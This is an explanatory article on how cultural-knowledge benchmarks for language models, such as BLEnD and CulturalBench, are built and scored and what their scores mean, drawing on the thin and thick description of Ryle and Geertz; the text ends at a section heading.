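# Cultural knowledge quizzes and tests of cultural nuance for language models

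## Knowledge quizzes and tests of nuance

People all over the world use chat assistants built on language models for letters, advice and small talk as well as for facts, so researchers have begun to test how well the models handle the customs and meanings of particular cultures. They mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare models. Many cultural benchmarks are knowledge quizzes, made up of short factual questions about food, holidays, etiquette and similar topics, each with an answer that the makers fixed in advance. Others are tests of nuance, in which a model has to interpret, apply or produce something whose appropriateness depends on the cultural context.

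A cup of tea is enough to show the difference. In Iran, when a host offers tea, the guest will often decline at first. The host offers again, perhaps more than once, and then the guest accepts. Both know that the first "no" settles nothing. Iranians call the wider code of courtesy *taarof*, and one benchmark, TaarofBench, deals with nothing else. Someone who wanted to test a model on the tea custom could write these items:

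1. A fact item. "In Iran, what does a guest customarily do when a host first offers tea?" The options are to accept with both hands, to decline politely, to ask the host to drink first, or to leave a coin on the tray.
2. A situation item. "Reza is visiting a colleague's parents in Shiraz for the first time. The mother offers him tea. He thanks her and says that she shouldn't go to any trouble. What should she do now?"
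3. A reply item. The model plays the host, at home in Shiraz. A visitor who has just driven for four hours says, "No, thank you, please don't trouble yourself." The model has to write the host's next words.

A model that picks "decline politely" knows the fact, at least in the sense that it gives the right answer. The situation item also requires the model to apply the fact. The item doesn't mention a custom, so the model has to recall the rule, recognize that Reza's words are a case of it, and work out what follows for the mother, even though the rule is usually stated in terms of guests.

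The reply item tests whether the model can interpret what this visitor means by "No, thank you" in this setting. "All right, just let me know if you change your mind" would be courteous in much of the English-speaking world, but in Shiraz it accepts her refusal too soon, and she probably wants the tea. If she is instead refusing for the third time and adds that her doctor has forbidden her caffeine, she means it. A model that has learned only that Iranian hosts insist will then press tea on someone who can't drink it.

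*Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) describes most work on culture and language technology in terms of the first two abilities, with researchers building or evaluating systems that know cultural facts and apply them where relevant. It also points to some tests that check whether a model's response demonstrates the knowledge, without asking for it directly. Many people who grew up in Shiraz would handle the tired visitor faultlessly but struggle to state the rule. The usual worry about models is that they can state the rule but not handle the visitor, because travel guides give the rule without teaching how to apply it.

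Value surveys are a separate subject. In these, researchers ask a model about attitudes, for instance on religion or the family, and compare its answers with those of a population. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) classifies these surveys as "culture-as-preference" and fact quizzes as "culture-as-knowledge".

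### How makers build and score a quiz

Some quiz makers ask people who live in the culture to write the questions. Others extract statements about customs automatically from large collections of text, or have a language model draft the questions. The method matters because a question taken from web pages about Iran, for example, covers something that someone thought worth writing down, often for foreigners, and the models being tested have probably trained on the same pages.

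The makers recruit local annotators, people from the culture, to write, answer or check items. The annotators' answers determine the reference answer, which the makers count as correct. Suppose five Iranians answer the fact item. Four say that the guest declines, and the fifth says that in her family people just take the tea. The makers can keep the majority's answer, accept both, or drop the item. If they keep the majority's answer, the quiz measures knowledge of what most of the recruits said. If they drop every item on which people disagree, they lose the customs that vary within the country. Zhou and colleagues reviewed the limitations acknowledged in 57 papers from 2022 to 2024, and one was that an annotator's personal preference might pass for a cultural fact. AlKhamissi and colleagues list treating individual annotators as representatives of a culture among six recurring faults in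 benchmarks.

In a multiple-choice question, the model picks one of several given answers, and the wrong ones are called distractors. The coin on the tray is a bad distractor because anyone would rule it out. "Accept with both hands" is a better one because it is good manners in Korea, so a model with a vague notion of Asian politeness may choose it. A right answer is weaker evidence of knowledge when the distractors are easy to rule out. If two of the four options are silly, a model that has never come across Iranian etiquette only has to guess between the other two.

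This bears on the chance level, the score that blind guessing would earn on average. It is one divided by the number of options, so 25% with four options and 50% on a yes-or-no question. Suppose a model knows a share *p* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. With *k* options per item its expected score *s* is

*s* = *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*, and therefore *p* = (*s* − 1/*k*)/(1 − 1/*k*).

After correcting for guessing, a score of 70% corresponds to knowing 60% of the answers on four-option items, but only 40% on yes-or-no items. The correction is rough because models seldom guess at random. They tend to choose the option that sounds most polite, or the longest one. An uneven answer key can also inflate scores. If "yes" is right for 70% of the items, a model that always answers "yes" scores 70% without knowing any of the answers. Small quizzes also leave more room for luck. On a hundred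 four-option items, a pure guesser will usually score between about 17% and 33%.

An open answer is one that the model writes itself, with no options shown. Guessing almost never works, and the model gets no hint from the wording of the options. But open answers are harder to mark. "Refuse once or twice", "say no out of politeness" and "taarof" are all good answers to the fact item, and a program that looks for the words "decline politely" would mark all of them wrong. Test makers can collect many acceptable answers for each question, as BLEnD does for everyday life in sixteen countries and regions.

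That doesn't work for an answer as long as the host's reply in Shiraz, which needs a rubric, a written list of scoring criteria. A rubric for the tea might require that the host repeat the offer, sound pleased to do so and make it easy for the visitor to say yes. Human graders are slow and expensive, so another language model, called a model judge, often grades the answers. The score then depends on how well both the judge and the tested model handle taarof.

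Test designers also choose whether to include a culture cue, which names the country or culture meant. The fact item opens with one, "In Iran", so the model only has to recall what it learned about Iran. Without the cue, it would have to infer whose customs apply from names, places and turns of phrase. The reply item has a weaker cue, the name of a city.

### What a score stands for

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A fact item is a good test of whether a model can give the textbook answer about tea in Iran. Validity becomes a problem when a benchmark combines a few thousand such items into a score for "cultural understanding".

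A model can get the fact item right without understanding hospitality. It may have seen the sentence in training, or it may have reached the answer by ruling out the coin and the two-handed cup. A person who understands hospitality well can also get the item wrong, like the annotator whose family just takes the tea. Claiming that fact items measure understanding therefore requires further evidence, such as whether models that score well on them also write better replies to the tired visitor, whether people from Shiraz outscore people who have only read about it, and whether scores hold up when the wording changes. If fact scores rose from one generation of models to the next while the replies stayed as clumsy as before, that would be a good reason to stop calling the fact score a measure of understanding.

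A quiz can also reach its ceiling, where scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates models. Models with these scores can still fail the reply item any number of times. The survey by Zhou and colleagues found that some papers acknowledged, as a limitation, their reliance on multiple-choice knowledge tests instead of tests of how a model responds.

The reply item isn't valid just because it is harder to mark. A model that insists on every occasion would pass it, for the wrong reason. Only the pair of items, the thirsty visitor and the one whose doctor has forbidden caffeine, can tell insistence from reading the guest. (Whether any collection of facts could amount to a culture in the first place is a larger dispute.)

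### Twitches and winks

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle introduced the idea behind tests of nuance in two essays of the late 1960s, in which he tried to say what Rodin's statue *The Thinker* is doing. In *The Interpretation of Cultures*, the anthropologist Clifford Geertz (1973) adopted Ryle's term "thick description" for what anthropologists do and retold the story that goes with it.

Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids, one because of a twitch and the other to signal to a friend. A camera would record the same movement for both, but as Geertz remarks, anyone who has had a twitch taken for a wink knows how large the difference is. The winker is communicating deliberately, to someone in particular, to get a particular message across, according to a socially established code, and without the rest of the company noticing. Where a public code makes that movement a signal, contracting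 the eyelid on purpose and winking are one act.

Then a third boy, who thought the wink clumsy, parodies it to amuse his friends. If unsure of his talent, he may first practise in front of a mirror at home. The original wink may also have been a fake, meant to make outsiders believe in a plot that didn't exist. A camera would still record only moving eyelids, and the thin description of what each boy does is "rapidly contracting his right eyelids". A thick description distinguishes winking from mocking a wink and from rehearsing the mockery.

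In *A confusion of tongues* (2002), the French philosopher Vincent Descombes returns to Ryle's essays to show how the layers of a description fit together. Ryle compared descriptions to sandwiches, some with a single thin filling and some with many. However many layers a description has, it describes one act. The winker does one thing, unlike a man who greets his aunt and pats her dog at the same time. Some verbs belong only to the upper layers. An officer can't order a soldier simply to obey. He has to name an action, such as lowering the arms, and the soldier obeys by doing it.

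Declining out of courtesy is a verb of this sort. The guest in Shiraz can do it only by saying or doing something else, here by saying "No, thank you". The thin description is that she says those words. A thicker description is that she is declining tea, and a still thicker one is that she is giving her host the chance to be generous and expects another offer. Her cousin might say the same words in the same kitchen to make fun of an aunt's elaborate manners, and the right response to him would be to laugh.

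The distinction between thin and thick judgments can be applied to benchmarks. A thin judgment concerns facts that can be looked up, while a thick one concerns meaning, connotation and fit in context. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) explains the distinction to AI researchers and says that it is a matter of degree and is not the same as the distinction between numbers and words. It also differs from the distinction between multiple-choice and open-ended questions. "Why does the guest decline?" is a thicker question than "What does the guest do?", but either could be asked in either format.

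Geertz was arguing against Ward Goodenough, another anthropologist, who held that a society's culture is the sum of the knowledge and beliefs a person needs to behave in ways its members will accept. On this view, describing a culture means writing out the rules an outsider would need to follow to pass for a native. The situation item fits this view, because the mother's next move follows from a rule. Geertz thought the view was confused, and observed that it leads to endless argument over whether such rules reflect what people really think or merely simulate it, a question that also comes up in debates about language models.

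Ryle and Geertz used "thick" somewhat differently, and the difference matters for scoring. According to Descombes, a thick description in Ryle's sense is still a description: the boy either winked or he didn't. If that holds for the guest in Shiraz, her "no" has a correct reading, which a benchmark can use as the reference answer. Geertz went further, holding that anthropologists interpret other people's interpretations. His example comes from the Moroccan highlands in 1912. Raiders from a rebellious Berber tribe robbed a Jewish trader named Cohen, who under the old trade pacts had a right to several times the value of his goods. The French had officially abolished the pacts, but Cohen went to collect anyway, with a friendly sheikh and some armed men. They seized the tribe's flocks and negotiated until the tribe agreed to pay him in sheep. When he returned with his sheep, the French took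 him for a spy for the rebels, jailed him and kept the animals.

Cohen and the Berbers saw the flock he brought down the road as payment of a debt, while the French saw it as a sign of treason. A benchmark with one reference answer would have to mark one of these readings wrong. Descombes objects that if everything is interpretation, nothing is left of the claim to describe. A test with no wrong answers would also be useless. It is probably sensible to follow Ryle and accept a single correct reading where the participants share a code, as host and guest in Shiraz usually do, and to record more than one where they don't. For example, a grandmother and a grandson home from ten years in Toronto may well disagree about what that "no" means.

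Text-only tests leave out images, voice and gesture, which people rely on a lot to understand each other. The host in Shiraz hears how firmly the visitor says no and sees whether she puts a hand over the glass. Kommers and colleagues mention the raised thumb, which signals approval in Western countries and can be an insult in parts of the Middle East and Africa. A written item can report such a gesture, but its wording may give away the interpretation the model is supposed to make. Descombes gives the example of a field notebook in which "an edifice taller than the others and guarded by armed men" and "the king's palace" may be the same building, but only the second entry explains anything about the society. Similarly, an item that begins "A boy winked" has already ruled out a twitch, and "Reza politely made a show of declining" has already answered the question about the tea. To test interpretation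 in writing, the item writer has to keep the description thin, report what Reza said, and leave the interpretation to the model.

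## BLEnD: the same everyday questions for sixteen countries and regions

BLEnD is a knowledge quiz about ordinary life, with questions such as when people have dinner or what schoolchildren eat as a snack. The questions ask for simple facts, but the answers are often hard to look up. In *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier benchmarks covered a single language or took their material from sources like Wikipedia, where people seldom mention which spices they cook with or what they eat on a birthday. Other researchers have since translated the benchmark into Portuguese as BLEnD-PT and reused its topics in JuICE, a test with open-ended answers.

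### How the makers built it

Native speakers from sixteen countries and regions first wrote questions about food, sport, family, education, work, and holidays and leisure. The sixteen include the United States, Spain, China and both Koreas, as well as Ethiopia, Northern Nigeria, Assam in India and West Java in Indonesia. According to *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes several of BLEnD's original makers, the question writers had to draw on their own country's background or common sense, avoid purely factual and yes-or-no questions, and work without search engines or language models. They were also told not to write questions that invite a stereotype, such as who usually does the house chores, and the makers deleted any that they spotted later.

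The makers turned the remaining questions into 500 templates in which they could swap in a different country's name. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (Branco, Silva and colleagues, 2026), which criticizes the method, illustrates it with a question that a Spanish writer could have contributed: "What is the most popular indoor sport in Spain?" The makers would replace Spain with Ethiopia, and a native speaker would translate the question into Amharic for Ethiopian annotators.

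At least five local people then answered each question for their own country. Each person could give up to three short answers, or say that they didn't know or that the question didn't apply to their culture.

Five people rarely use the same words, so the last step was to merge their answers. "Apple" and "apples" became one answer, while "fruit" and "mango" stayed separate because a mango is only one kind of fruit. The team removed irrelevant answers, such as "noodles" to a question about fruit. Native speakers checked the English translations of the answers, and annotators listed synonyms and variant spellings.

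Fourteen of the sixteen countries and regions have one set of 500 questions in a local language and another in English, while the United States and the United Kingdom have only an English set. These thirty sets contain 15,000 short-answer items in thirteen languages, and about 37,600 multiple-choice items bring the total to more than 52,000. But all of the items are based on the same 500 questions, so a badly framed question appears in the set for every country and region.

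### How they score it

On the short-answer items, a model gets the point if its answer matches any accepted answer. Suppose five annotators name the most common snack for schoolchildren in Australia. Four say "fruit", two add "muesli bar", and the fifth says "Vegemite sandwich". A model that answers "muesli bars" gets the point, provided that the program strips plural endings before comparing. "Vegemite sandwich" also gets the point, even though only one annotator gave it. "An apple" gets nothing unless an annotator listed apples. When a country's annotators disagree, its items have more accepted answers, which makes them easier.

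Ousidhoum and colleagues keep this exact matching on purpose, because an answer can be close in meaning and still wrong, just as a croissant for breakfast isn't the same as cake or bread. But the program also rejects good answers, especially in languages whose words change form a lot. One team that tested its system in 2026 asked people to grade the Persian answers, and their scores were 18 percentage points higher than the program's.

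The multiple-choice version is in English only. The correct option is the answer that most annotators in the country gave, and the three distractors represent other countries or regions. Annotators check that only one option is right. An item about breakfast in Ethiopia might offer injera (a sour flatbread), rice porridge, croissants and tortillas. The distractors are plausible because people somewhere eat all of these foods. Still, a model can pick injera just by associating it with Ethiopia, without having learned when Ethiopians eat it.

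The 37,600 items cover only 8,000 combinations of question and country, so many repeat a question for the same country with different distractors. A model that is wrong about breakfast in Ethiopia may lose several points for that one gap in its knowledge.

### Scores in 2024 and 2026

In 2024 GPT-4 was the best of the models that Myung and colleagues tested, and its short-answer scores for different cultures differed by up to 57 percentage points. The models did better on cultures with a large presence online. They also did better in the local language than in English when that language had plenty of training text, but did better in English for cultures with low-resource languages, which have little such text. Myung and colleagues included Amharic, Hausa and Azerbaijani in the low-resource group.

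More recent scores come from SemEval, a yearly contest in which teams test their systems on the same language tasks. For 2026, Ousidhoum and colleagues extended BLEnD to more countries and languages, including Japan, Morocco, Ireland and Sri Lanka. They also ran GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, with a simple prompt for comparison. On the original short-answer questions, it scored 80% for the United States and 32% for Northern Nigeria in Hausa, still a gap of 48 points.

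GPT-4.1's scores also show how much the language still mattered:

| Country or region | Local language | Score in that language | Score in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Chinese | 74.2% | 68.8% |
| Greece | Greek | 69.4% | 64.2% |
| Azerbaijan | Azerbaijani | 68.4% | 61.8% |
| Assam | Assamese | 47.6% | 54.2% |
| Ethiopia | Amharic | 35.4% | 42.2% |
| France (new) | French | 78.6% | 67.4% |
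| Japan (new) | Japanese | 66.4% | 54.0% |
| Ireland (new) | Irish | 41.0% | 60.0% |
| Morocco (new) | Arabic | 31.2% | 43.4% |

Azerbaijani now groups with the larger languages, at least for this model. The Irish results show that a low score doesn't necessarily mean a model lacks knowledge about the country. The same model scored 19 points lower on questions about Ireland when they were in Irish. The drop must have more to do with reading and writing Irish, or with the matching of Irish word forms, than with knowledge of what people in Ireland eat.

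Top scores on the multiple-choice version are close to the maximum. GPT-4.1 scored 87.9% on the original items, or about 84% after correction for guessing. The winning team reached 98.5% with GPT-5-mini, but it gave the model more help than it would get in an ordinary chat. The team had the model reason step by step, corrected inconsistent answers by a vote across countries, and had three copies of a model debate the remaining errors. Even without these aids, GPT-4.1 averaged 92.7% on the newly built sets, compared with 94.8% for the winner. The winner's scores on those sets ranged from 87% for Saudi Arabia to 99.5% for Bulgaria, so there is still room for improvement on some countries.

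The best average on the new short-answer sets was only 59.5%, reached both by GPT-4.1 alone and by a system that looked up cultural information and passed it to the newer GPT-5.2-chat. It is unclear how much of the missing 40% is due to model errors. The scoring program rejects some correct answers, and a sixth Moroccan would sometimes give an answer that none of the first five gave, so the highest score a knowledgeable person could get may be well below 100%.

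The original short answers have a different problem, which is that the systems tested may have had access to them. The same look-up system scored at least 93% for every country. For Ethiopia it got 97.8% in both Amharic and English, and its scores in the two languages were also identical for most of the other countries. Cultural knowledge is unlikely to explain this, because every other result suggests that the language makes a difference. BLEnD's answers have been public since 2024, and Ousidhoum and colleagues think it plausible that developers fine-tuned GPT-5 and Gemini on them. The answers may also have been in the collection that the system searched. A very high score on the original short answers is therefore now weak evidence of cultural knowledge, and the same will probably become true of the new sets.

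### Thanksgiving in Northern Nigeria

Myung and colleagues used one set of questions for all sixteen places so they could compare the results directly. If Greek annotators had written mostly about Easter and Algerian ones mostly about football, a difference in scores might have come from the topics. Ousidhoum and colleagues add that, because the multiple-choice items repeat the same English question for several regions with different options, a model has to reason about the region instead of relying on one memorized answer.

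But some questions are about holidays that people in the country or region don't celebrate. Branco and colleagues found one in Chinese about the main dish for Thanksgiving in China. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) quotes "What is the main dish for Thanksgiving in Northern Nigeria?" and a similar question about Halloween there.

Such an item does little harm if most annotators mark it as not applicable and the scorer then leaves it out. But if one or two annotators answer anyway, perhaps from what they have seen in American films, "turkey" becomes an accepted answer, and a model that correctly says people in Kano don't celebrate Thanksgiving is marked wrong. The prompt for GPT-4.1 in 2026 also required one concise answer without explanation, which discourages that reply.

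Sharing questions also limits what the makers can ask. A question about taarof would be as odd in Mexico as the Thanksgiving dish is in Kano, so questions like it rarely fit a shared set. The set favours things that every country has in some form, like snacks and school sports. Branco and colleagues think people should have been wary of a test of individual cultures that consists mostly of the same questions with different country names.

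BLEnD is better for comparing models on one country than for comparing a model's scores across countries. The same question can have two accepted answers in one country and nine in another, and the matching program is more accurate in some languages than in others. It scored those Persian answers 18 points too low, three times the difference between GPT-4.1's scores for the United States and for China in Chinese.

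### What young people usually drink

Questions that make sense everywhere can still be poor tests. One of BLEnD's Spanish items is "What do young people from Spain usually drink at the night club?" Branco and colleagues observe that questions like this call for generic sentences as answers. A generic sentence says something about a group without saying how many of its members it is true of. For example, "Ducks lay eggs" is true, although drakes and ducklings lay none. "Ducks are female" sounds false, although more ducks are female than lay eggs. So the truth of a generic can't depend on reaching some percentage. It depends more on what is characteristic of the group, which leaves room for exceptions. One Italian who can't ski would refute "All Italians are good skiers" but not "Italians are good skiers", which is Branco and colleagues' example of a stereotype in this form.

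The annotators answered the nightclub question from their impressions, although the word "usually" suggests a count. One may have been thinking of students in Madrid, and another of cousins in a seaside town. Different people notice different generalizations about the same subject, as Branco and colleagues say, so they don't settle on a single answer.

Several people are most likely to agree on the group's public image. A model trained on little about Spanish nightlife beyond travel articles will produce the same image, and it gets the point if an annotator gave that answer too. A few words leave no room for a better-informed model to explain how the drinks vary with age, city and price, and answering "It depends" scores zero.

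The instructions from BLEnD's makers probably made generic questions more common. The makers wanted to avoid encyclopedic facts, which are all over the web, and a writer who can't ask when a festival began will probably ask what people usually do at it instead. Branco and colleagues quote such a question from BLEnD, about how people in Greece celebrate New Year's Day, and think such questions invite tourist clichés.

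One of the stronger multiple-choice teams in the 2026 contest told its models to prefer nationally prominent customs where regions differ, and to disregard exaggerated stereotypes unless they reflect mainstream practice. These instructions are useful for guessing what most of five annotators said, but a model that followed them would be less helpful to someone in a region with its own customs.

Stereotyped answers aren't always marked correct. Another team reviewed a sample of its models' answers and reported overgeneralizations, including stereotypes about Japan, as a common fault. But some stereotypes are accurate, such as the one that people in Spain eat dinner late. When a model gives a stereotyped answer and the annotators agree with it, you can't tell from the score whether the model knows anything beyond the stereotype.

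Instead of using a generic, a test could ask what share of young Spaniards order each drink. Five annotators are far too few to supply the reference answer. If three of the five name the same drink, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 15% to 95%, and that assumes the five are a random sample, which they aren't. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) had models predict how particular groups answer opinion surveys. The percentages the models wrote were closer to the real results than the probabilities they assigned to the answer options. But on average over three models, the option with the highest written percentage differed from the one the model would have chosen on 37% of the questions from the World Values Survey. A model might therefore estimate the share for each drink well and still answer BLEnD's question with a drink other than the one it gave the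 highest percentage.

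## CulturalBench: questions written to defeat models and checked by local people

BLEnD's shared questions leave out most customs that belong to one place, and they were not chosen for their difficulty. For *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), people wrote questions about one culture at a time while trying to make a language model fail, and five local people then checked each answer. The benchmark has 1,696 questions on 45 regions, including Bangladesh, Zimbabwe and Peru, and covers 17 topics, from food preferences to greetings.

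Other papers give a smaller number because the team released a first version in 2024. The dataset card for *CulturalBench* listed 1,227 questions at that time, and the set had grown to 1,696 when the team published the paper in July 2025. Researchers still use both versions, so two CulturalBench scores may come from different questions. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses the larger set, while *CAReDiO* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026) uses the smaller one.

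### Writing against an opponent

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weak points. The team first tried this on cultural knowledge in a pilot, which *CulturalTeaming* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. They recruited 45 people at an academic institution for one-hour workshops. Each participant turned a situation from their own experience into a multiple-choice question and submitted it to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a fairly cheap OpenAI model. The program showed the model's answer and the model's confidence in it. The participant could then reword the question and try again as often as they liked before recording the correct answer and the reason for it.

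Some participants typed in one sentence about a situation, a language model drafted the question, and GPT-4 suggested ways to make it harder. The others wrote their own drafts and saw only a fixed list of revision strategies. The models' help didn't save a significant amount of time on the first draft, but it seems to have been useful to people who had run out of ideas after several revisions.

One of the resulting questions is about etiquette at company dinners in South Korea. GPT-4 chose the correct option, which is to look away from elders while drinking. The other models chose the option of holding the glass with both hands when a younger person is pouring. The real custom applies when an older person is pouring, so this option is a very good distractor for a model that has only half learned the rule.

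But the strategies on the list included negating the question and swapping in synonyms, which can make a question harder without requiring more cultural knowledge. A model that gets "Which of these would a Korean guest not do?" wrong may simply have missed the "not".

### What a vote of four out of five keeps

The full CulturalBench includes a question only if at least four of the five checkers agreed on the answer. This rule is much stricter than BLEnD's, which gives a model the point for matching a single annotator's answer. Requiring agreement mostly prevents a question writer's personal habit from passing for a national custom.

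A little arithmetic shows what else the rule does. Suppose that a share *p* of the people in a country would give a certain answer, and that the five checkers are a random sample of them. The probability that at least four give that answer is

*p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*).

If 90% of people in the country would give an answer, it has a 92% chance of getting the four votes. If 60% would, the chance is 34%. If only 20% would, for example because the custom belongs to one region or religious community, the chance is less than 1%. The vote therefore keeps what nearly everyone in the country recognizes and discards most of what varies within it, even when everyone in the group concerned knows the custom. It also hides any remaining dissent, like that of the Iranian annotator whose family just takes the tea.

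The vote probably also affects the 92.4% human accuracy that Chiu and colleagues report. If they calculated it from the checkers' own answers, it couldn't have been below 80%, because they had already removed every question with two or more dissenters. It would be exactly 92.4% if the checkers were unanimous on 62% of the questions and had one dissenter on each of the rest. A figure calculated this way would measure agreement among the checkers, and people who had never seen the questions might do worse.

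### Easy and Hard

CulturalBench has two scoring modes. Easy is ordinary multiple choice with four options. In Hard, the model sees the question with the four answers one at a time and judges each true or false. According to Yao and colleagues, it gets the point only if all four judgments are correct.

One of the questions asks how people in Moroccan culture typically greet people they know on the street. Lossfunk's *Multilingual_CulturalBench*, a translated version of the benchmark, gives the four options. Here is how a model could pass the question on Easy and fail it on Hard:

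| Answer shown | Reference answer | Model's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| By saying "peace be upon you" | True | True |
| By saying "hello" | False | True |
| By hugging them | False | False |
| By giving a casual nod | False | False |

In the Easy version, the model picks "peace be upon you" because it is clearly the most Moroccan of the four options, and it gets the point. In the Hard version, it also accepts "hello" and gets no point, although three of its four judgments are correct.

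It's hard to call that mistake ignorance. Moroccans often shorten the longer greeting to "salam", which an English speaker might well translate as "hello". In Lossfunk's Hebrew version the two options are "shalom aleichem" and "shalom", so the wrong answer is a shorter form of the right one. On Easy a model only has to find the best answer, but on Hard it has to guess how common a greeting must be before the makers count it as typical, because "typically" sets no threshold. That word makes this a generic question, like many of BLEnD's.

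Random guessing scores 25% on Easy. On Hard, a model that picks "true" or "false" with equal probability gets all four judgments right with probability (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%. It can do slightly better by answering "true" less often. If only one answer is true and the model answers "true" with probability *q*, it passes the question with probability *q*(1 − *q*)³, which peaks at 10.5% when *q* is 1/4.

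A model that always answers "false" gets three quarters of the judgments right on such questions but never gets a whole question right, which is a good reason for the all-or-nothing rule. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* uses the Hard questions for five countries but scores each judgment separately, so its results aren't comparable with ordinary Hard scores.

### Chopsticks and spoons

The Hard version can also test models on questions with more than one correct answer, which multiple choice handles badly. Chiu and colleagues give the example "What utensils do the Chinese usually use?" Chopsticks and spoons are both correct, so a model that accepts only chopsticks matches the stereotype but misses part of the answer. They found that models often do poorly on such questions and conclude that models tend to "overfit to a single answer".

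On a more charitable reading, the model has learned that people in China eat soup with spoons but answered as if the question were about what is distinctive of Chinese dining. Asking it directly about soup could show which reading is correct.

Either way, the utensils question complements the Moroccan greeting question. A model fails the greeting question by accepting too much and the utensils question by accepting too little, so it can't pass both by being generally lenient or strict.

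Such questions need care when the makers convert them into separate true-or-false judgments on each option. A question from the pilot asks what counts as vegetarian in India, lists three diets and gives "all of the above" as the correct option. The writer explains that all three diets count, as different types. After conversion, each diet is also a true answer, so a key that marked only the last option as true would penalize models for correctly accepting the three diets.

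### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The models that Chiu and colleagues tested scored between 28.7% and 61.5% on Hard. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, did best across cultures. It beat models from the French company Mistral on European culture and from the Chinese company DeepSeek on Chinese culture, so a developer's home country doesn't seem to make much difference. The models generally did worst on North Africa, South America and the Middle East. On the first version of the benchmark, GPT-4o scored 27.3 percentage points lower on Hard than on Easy.

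Yao and colleagues tested some newer models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Their scores are averages over about a third of the regions:

| Model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.8% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4.1, told to play a person from the culture | 89.3% | 63.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.1% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B, further trained on CultureInstruct | 76.2% | 18.2% |
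| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.0% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, further trained on CultureBank | 72.3% | 27.3% |

On Easy, the best models are within a few points of the human figure. On Hard, GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o had a year earlier, although the two results cover different regions and possibly different questions. Guessing explains little of the gap between Easy and Hard, since GPT-5 would still have about 85% on Easy and 57% on Hard after correcting for it. The all-or-nothing rule explains more. If GPT-5 made only one wrong judgment on each question it failed, it got 90% of the individual judgments right.

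Two of the models had further training on collections of text about cultures. Qwen was trained on CultureBank, which comes from TikTok and Reddit, and Gemma on CultureInstruct, which was filtered from a large general corpus. Qwen was as good as before at picking the best of four answers on Easy but lost almost 12 points on Hard. Gemma lost 6 points on Easy and 28 on Hard. If either model had lost enough knowledge of the world's customs to explain its drop on Hard, its Easy score would have collapsed too. More likely the training changed how readily the models answer "true". A Hard score therefore depends a good deal on this tendency, as well as on what the model knows.

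The most recent results are for small open models. *Apertus 1.5* (October 2026), a report on a family of such models, gives 78.1% for Qwen3.5 9B, 70.6% for OLMo 3 7B, 69.9% for Apertus 1.5 8B and 67.2% for the older Llama 3.1 8B. These are presumably Easy scores, given how the similarly sized Qwen2.5 did on each mode. With fewer than 2,000 questions, the margin of error is more than two points either way, so OLMo and Apertus are too close to rank.

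### Fair and unfair opponents

Writing questions to defeat one model makes comparisons with other models harder to interpret. Two models might each correctly answer 70% of the questions a Moroccan writer could ask, with unrelated errors. If writers keep only the questions that the first model gets wrong, it scores zero and the second scores 70%, although they did equally well on the full set. If both models made the same errors, both would score zero. A model's score therefore drops more the more its errors overlap with the first model's, and models trained on similar data probably make similar errors.

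The pilot was less extreme, because the team also kept questions that GPT-3.5 Turbo had answered correctly. That model scored 39.7% on the 252 questions, behind Llama 70B at 44.4% and Yi 34B at 44.8%. Participants had been looking for GPT-3.5 Turbo's mistakes in particular, so its lower score doesn't show that it knew less about culture than those two. GPT-4 Turbo scored 72.2%, and selection is unlikely to explain all of its lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo, especially as the two models come from the same company.

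Most of the added difficulty seems to have carried over to models other than the opponent, GPT-3.5 Turbo. On questions that participants wrote without GPT-4's help, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 49% to 37.5% by the tenth revision. GPT-4 Turbo's fell almost as much, from 61% to 50%, and Llama's fell by more than GPT-3.5 Turbo's. These figures are rough, because few questions can have gone through ten revisions. Chiu and colleagues still recommend picking the opponent at random from several models, including stronger ones, if the aim is to challenge the best models.

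Comparisons between cultures have a similar weakness, and writing the questions to defeat a different model wouldn't fix it. The nine models in the pilot averaged 70% on the 16 questions about American culture and 50% on the 80 about Chinese culture. The models may well know more about the United States, but 16 questions is a small sample, and the people who wrote about China may just have been better at writing questions that models get wrong.

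## Tuguesice-PT: questions that do not name the culture

The questions in BLEnD and CulturalBench usually contain a culture cue, such as "in Greece" or "in Moroccan culture". People seldom give one when they talk to a chatbot. A student in Porto would ask when the republican revolution took place without mentioning Portugal. Branco and colleagues argue that a quiz that names the country gives the model help it won't get in ordinary use. Their benchmark, Tuguesice-PT, has 327 questions in Portuguese about Portugal, and the writers had to leave out the country's name.

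Silva, Gomes and Branco (2026), in *CLARIN-PT-LDB*, illustrate the difference with two questions. Any capable model can answer "What is the capital of Portugal?" But if the question is only "What is the capital?", asked in Portuguese, a model might answer Lisbon or Brasília, and its answer shows which country it defaults to.

Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) had already measured the same effect in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. They report that GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answered "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan. In their tests on several languages, models usually scored more than 10 percentage points higher on English questions that said where the user lived than on the same questions in the local language without that information. A single local word, such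 as the name of a dish or a city, closed much of the gap. But naming the country also made the models' short stories more alike and more stereotyped.

### Keeping Portugal out of the questions

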